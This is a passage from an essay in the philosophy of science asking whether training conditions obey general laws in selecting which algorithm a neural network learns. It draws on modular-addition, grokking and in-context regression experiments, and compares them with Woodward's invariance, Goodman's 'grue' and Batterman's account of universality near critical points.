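More demanding training conditions can narrow the range of algorithms a network might learn. For example, Qin and colleagues' networks reliably learned a general rule only when the training sentences were varied enough.

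Width, initialization scale and optimizer affect how a network acquires its inner structure, but they are not part of its goal or outer environment. Herbert Simon notes that explaining Arctic animals' white fur as camouflage is incomplete without natural selection or an equivalent mechanism. A theory of algorithm selection likewise has to include the training process.

### How the results measure up

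Nguyen and Reddy have the best result on unseen cases. They used the memorizing speed of separate networks to predict accurately how the threshold for copying labels grows with context length. Song and Ye's prediction was less accurate, putting the limit of consistent grokking too low. Wurgaft and colleagues used a less demanding test, since they checked their three-parameter formula mainly between points they had used to fit it.

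Neural networks are well suited to tests of invariance because researchers can retrain one from the same initial weights with a single setting changed. In a drug trial, researchers cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it, so they have to compare groups.

Changing one setting often changes several causes at once, which violates Woodward's conditions. Changing the attention rate or the width had this problem in the clock and pizza experiments. Gibson and colleagues intervened more cleanly by weakening the learning signal for a single attention pattern, which moved the threshold for induction heads.

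The effect of the number of tasks in regression is an example of limited invariance. Lengthening a random list of tasks moves networks towards ridge regression, but Turnbull and Simon changed whether a network memorized its tasks without changing the length of the list. So the rule about list length, like the rule about the spring, has limits. It holds for random lists but can fail for specially constructed ones. A rule about how closely a list resembles the underlying distribution might cover both kinds of list, which would make it deeper in Woodward's sense.

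Some thresholds also follow regular patterns. The threshold for regression grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, both in experiments by Raventós and colleagues and in the theory of linear attention, although the experiments and the theory give very different values for it.

There is weaker evidence that fitted numbers carry over to new settings. Neither of the two 2026 studies of weight decay shows that its exponent for the time to generalize holds for other tasks and network types. By Mitchell's standard, a researcher would have to check the architecture, data share, learning rate and step limit before relying on either exponent.

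### Classes drawn to fit the laws

Any rule about proportions depends on how researchers classify algorithms, and they could choose classes that make the rule true. Goodman's invented colour "grue" illustrates a similar danger. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but only "green" is a sensible basis for predicting the colour of the remaining emeralds. Someone could similarly define a class of algorithms as "clock in networks narrower than 512, pizza in wider ones" and claim that the learned class stays the same as width increases.

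The map of clocks and pizzas has a milder form of this problem. It depends on cut-offs that Zhong and colleagues chose, and it covers only networks with clean circles. If clock and pizza belong to one class, as the 2025 papers argue, there is no boundary between two algorithms, although the order parameters may still change gradually.

Researchers can guard against this by fixing the classes before drawing the map and checking that the classes also predict something else. When Li and colleagues tested the parentheses networks on a new type of string, the networks formed distinct clusters, so the main division did not depend on an arbitrary cut-off. In the Markov-chain networks, measurements of attention reproduced a map based on outputs.

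The level of detail of the description also matters. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) discusses whether changes in a cause correspond to changes in its effect, and whether the description of either contains irrelevant detail. If researchers classified networks for addition modulo 59 by their exact frequencies, a network with three of the 29 frequencies could have any of 3,654 combinations, far too many to map with a few hundred runs.

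Width and weight decay can affect how many frequencies a network uses, but not which ones it tends to use. All frequencies are equivalent when p is prime, so if the initial weights and the choice of training data favour no symbol, every frequency should be equally common across many seeds, whatever the width or weight decay.

### Laws for one task only

Even the direction of an effect can change with the setting. Weight decay pushed the parentheses networks towards counting at some depths and towards nesting at another. A rule found on one task may therefore fail on another.

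Woodward would reply that a generalization with narrow scope can still explain the cases it covers. A spring can obey F = −kX even if other springs do not. Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, similarly treats experimental biology as an exploration of contingent regularities. But if every task needed its own rule, experiments on small tasks would be little help in predicting what larger networks learn.

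The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues falls between a general law and a separate rule for each task. The same equation fits regression, urn and classification tasks, but the researchers had to refit its three constants for every map. Hooke's law also needs a new constant k for each type of spring, though engineers can often calculate k from the spring's material and shape. The formula would be much more useful if researchers could calculate its constants from the network and the task. As a first step, Wurgaft and colleagues found that one constant falls exponentially as the network's inner layers get wider.

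### Regularities that reflect engineers' habits

Engineers choose the training conditions, so a pattern across many networks might reflect their customs rather than a law. Kenneth Waters distinguishes biological generalizations about what a kind of thing does from those about how such things are distributed. For example, blood vessels with a lot of elastin, a stretchy protein, expand when they contain more fluid, which is a causal regularity. Major arteries contain more elastin than other vessels, which is a fact about distribution.

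The number of the world's networks that use a particular algorithm is also a fact about distribution, and it would change if engineers adopted different settings. The proposal is about how an algorithm's share changes when someone changes a setting. Assigning the setting at random, as in the experiments on attention rate, prevents the experimenters' preferences from creating a false correlation.

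Researchers can find out whether a background condition matters only by varying it, so random assignment cannot reveal the effect of a condition that everyone keeps the same. For example, weight decay seemed necessary for grokking in many networks until researchers removed the rounding problem behind softmax collapse. The apparent rule had probably depended, unnoticed, on the usual way of calculating the softmax.

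### Several mechanisms of selection

Selection may have several mechanisms. Varma and colleagues explain the effect of dataset size by the efficiency of circuits. Gibson and colleagues explain one threshold in Markov-chain learning by a race between circuits and another by limited capacity. In Whittington and Dorrell's four-point example, energy use and learning speed give exactly the same boundary. If different mechanisms can produce the same map from training conditions to algorithms, then selection is multiply realizable too, and a rule that holds under one mechanism may fail under another.

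Physics offers a possible reply. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, discusses how very different materials behave alike near a critical point. Below its critical temperature, a fluid can exist as liquid and vapour together. The difference Ψ between their densities shrinks to zero as the temperature approaches the critical value, following

Ψ ∝ ε^β

where ε is the relative distance from the critical temperature. Magnetization follows the same law in a magnet. Batterman lists these exponents:

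| System | β |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, liquid and vapour | 0.35 |
| Superfluid helium | 0.359 |
| Ising model of a magnet, three dimensions | 0.315 |
| Ising model of a magnet, two dimensions | 0.125 |

Batterman treats the three-dimensional values as equal within experimental error. With β = 0.35, halving the distance from the critical temperature reduces the density difference by about 22% in any fluid. The critical temperatures differ widely, at 647 K for water and 304 K for carbon dioxide.

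The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, but not on most microscopic details. For example, when physicists gradually strengthen the interactions between more distant neighbours in a model magnet, its curves keep the same form after a change of scale. They explain this with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages over small regions and tracks how the description of the system changes. Details whose influence fades in this process are irrelevant to the critical behaviour. Physicists can therefore derive that a detail is irrelevant, as well as observe it.

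Philosophers disagree about what makes renormalization group explanations explanatory. In *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, Reutlinger (2016) argues against Batterman that they work by identifying properties that different systems share. Under either view, researchers studying networks would need to find out which features affect the selection of algorithms and why the others do not.

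The theory of linear attention comes closest to a law. In its limit, the results depend on the numbers of tasks, examples and prompts only through their ratios to powers of the dimension. Lu and colleagues found nearly coinciding curves for ordinary transformers, which resemble a famous plot in which data from eight different fluids fall on one curve. But the transformers differed mainly in the size of the task, so the parallel would be closer if different architectures and kinds of task gave the same curve.

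In other cases, the evidence that a detail doesn't affect which algorithm a network learns is only empirical. For example, the same training conditions still led to the clock and pizza algorithms when ReLU was replaced with a smoother function, but nobody has derived why.

Under universality, thresholds could differ between networks, as critical temperatures do between fluids, but networks in the same class would need to have the same exponents. The two exponents for weight decay can't be used to test this, because the studies fitted different formulas. Nguyen and Reddy's result suggests that some exponents depend on details, because theirs came from how quickly particular networks memorized. If memorizing time had grown in proportion to the number of items, the same theory would have given an exponent of 1 instead of 1.43.

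No one seems to have derived a general rule for which details don't affect the algorithm a nonlinear network learns. Researchers can still test particular mechanisms. For example, if removing weight decay did not change the dataset size at which ungrokking begins, that size would not depend on circuit efficiency.

### Stability in the algorithm itself

A rival view is that the stable object is the coarse algorithm, and that selection laws concern only its details. *Laws of biological design* (2010) makes a comparable argument against Beatty. The shell of a spherical virus consists of 60T subunits, where

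T = h² + hk + k²

and h and k are whole numbers. A shell can therefore have 60, 180 or 240 subunits, but not 120. The paper argues that this is a distinctly biological law even if evolution might never have produced spherical viruses. In the same way, a law about an algorithm could hold wherever that algorithm occurs, without predicting when a network will learn it.

Work on modular addition gives this view some support. Networks with and without attention represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, while training conditions affect details such as the number of frequencies and how closely the phases match. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a similar pattern for other mathematical groups, called weak universality, in which networks share a general algorithm but differ in the details.

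The view is much less convincing for parentheses or regression. Counting and nesting give different answers on new strings, and the memorizing and generalizing predictions differ on new tasks. Researchers could group each pair as "methods that work on the training data", but that would add hardly anything to the description of the task. A useful coarse class has to predict something more, as the wave description does by explaining why one frequency is not enough.

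The two views are compatible if they apply to different cases. If every seed leads to the same coarse class over a wide range of conditions, that class's share q is 1 throughout, and researchers can study the algorithm directly. If q varies, they also need a rule for selection. Such a rule can be useful even within one class, because details such as the phases of the waves can affect behaviour.
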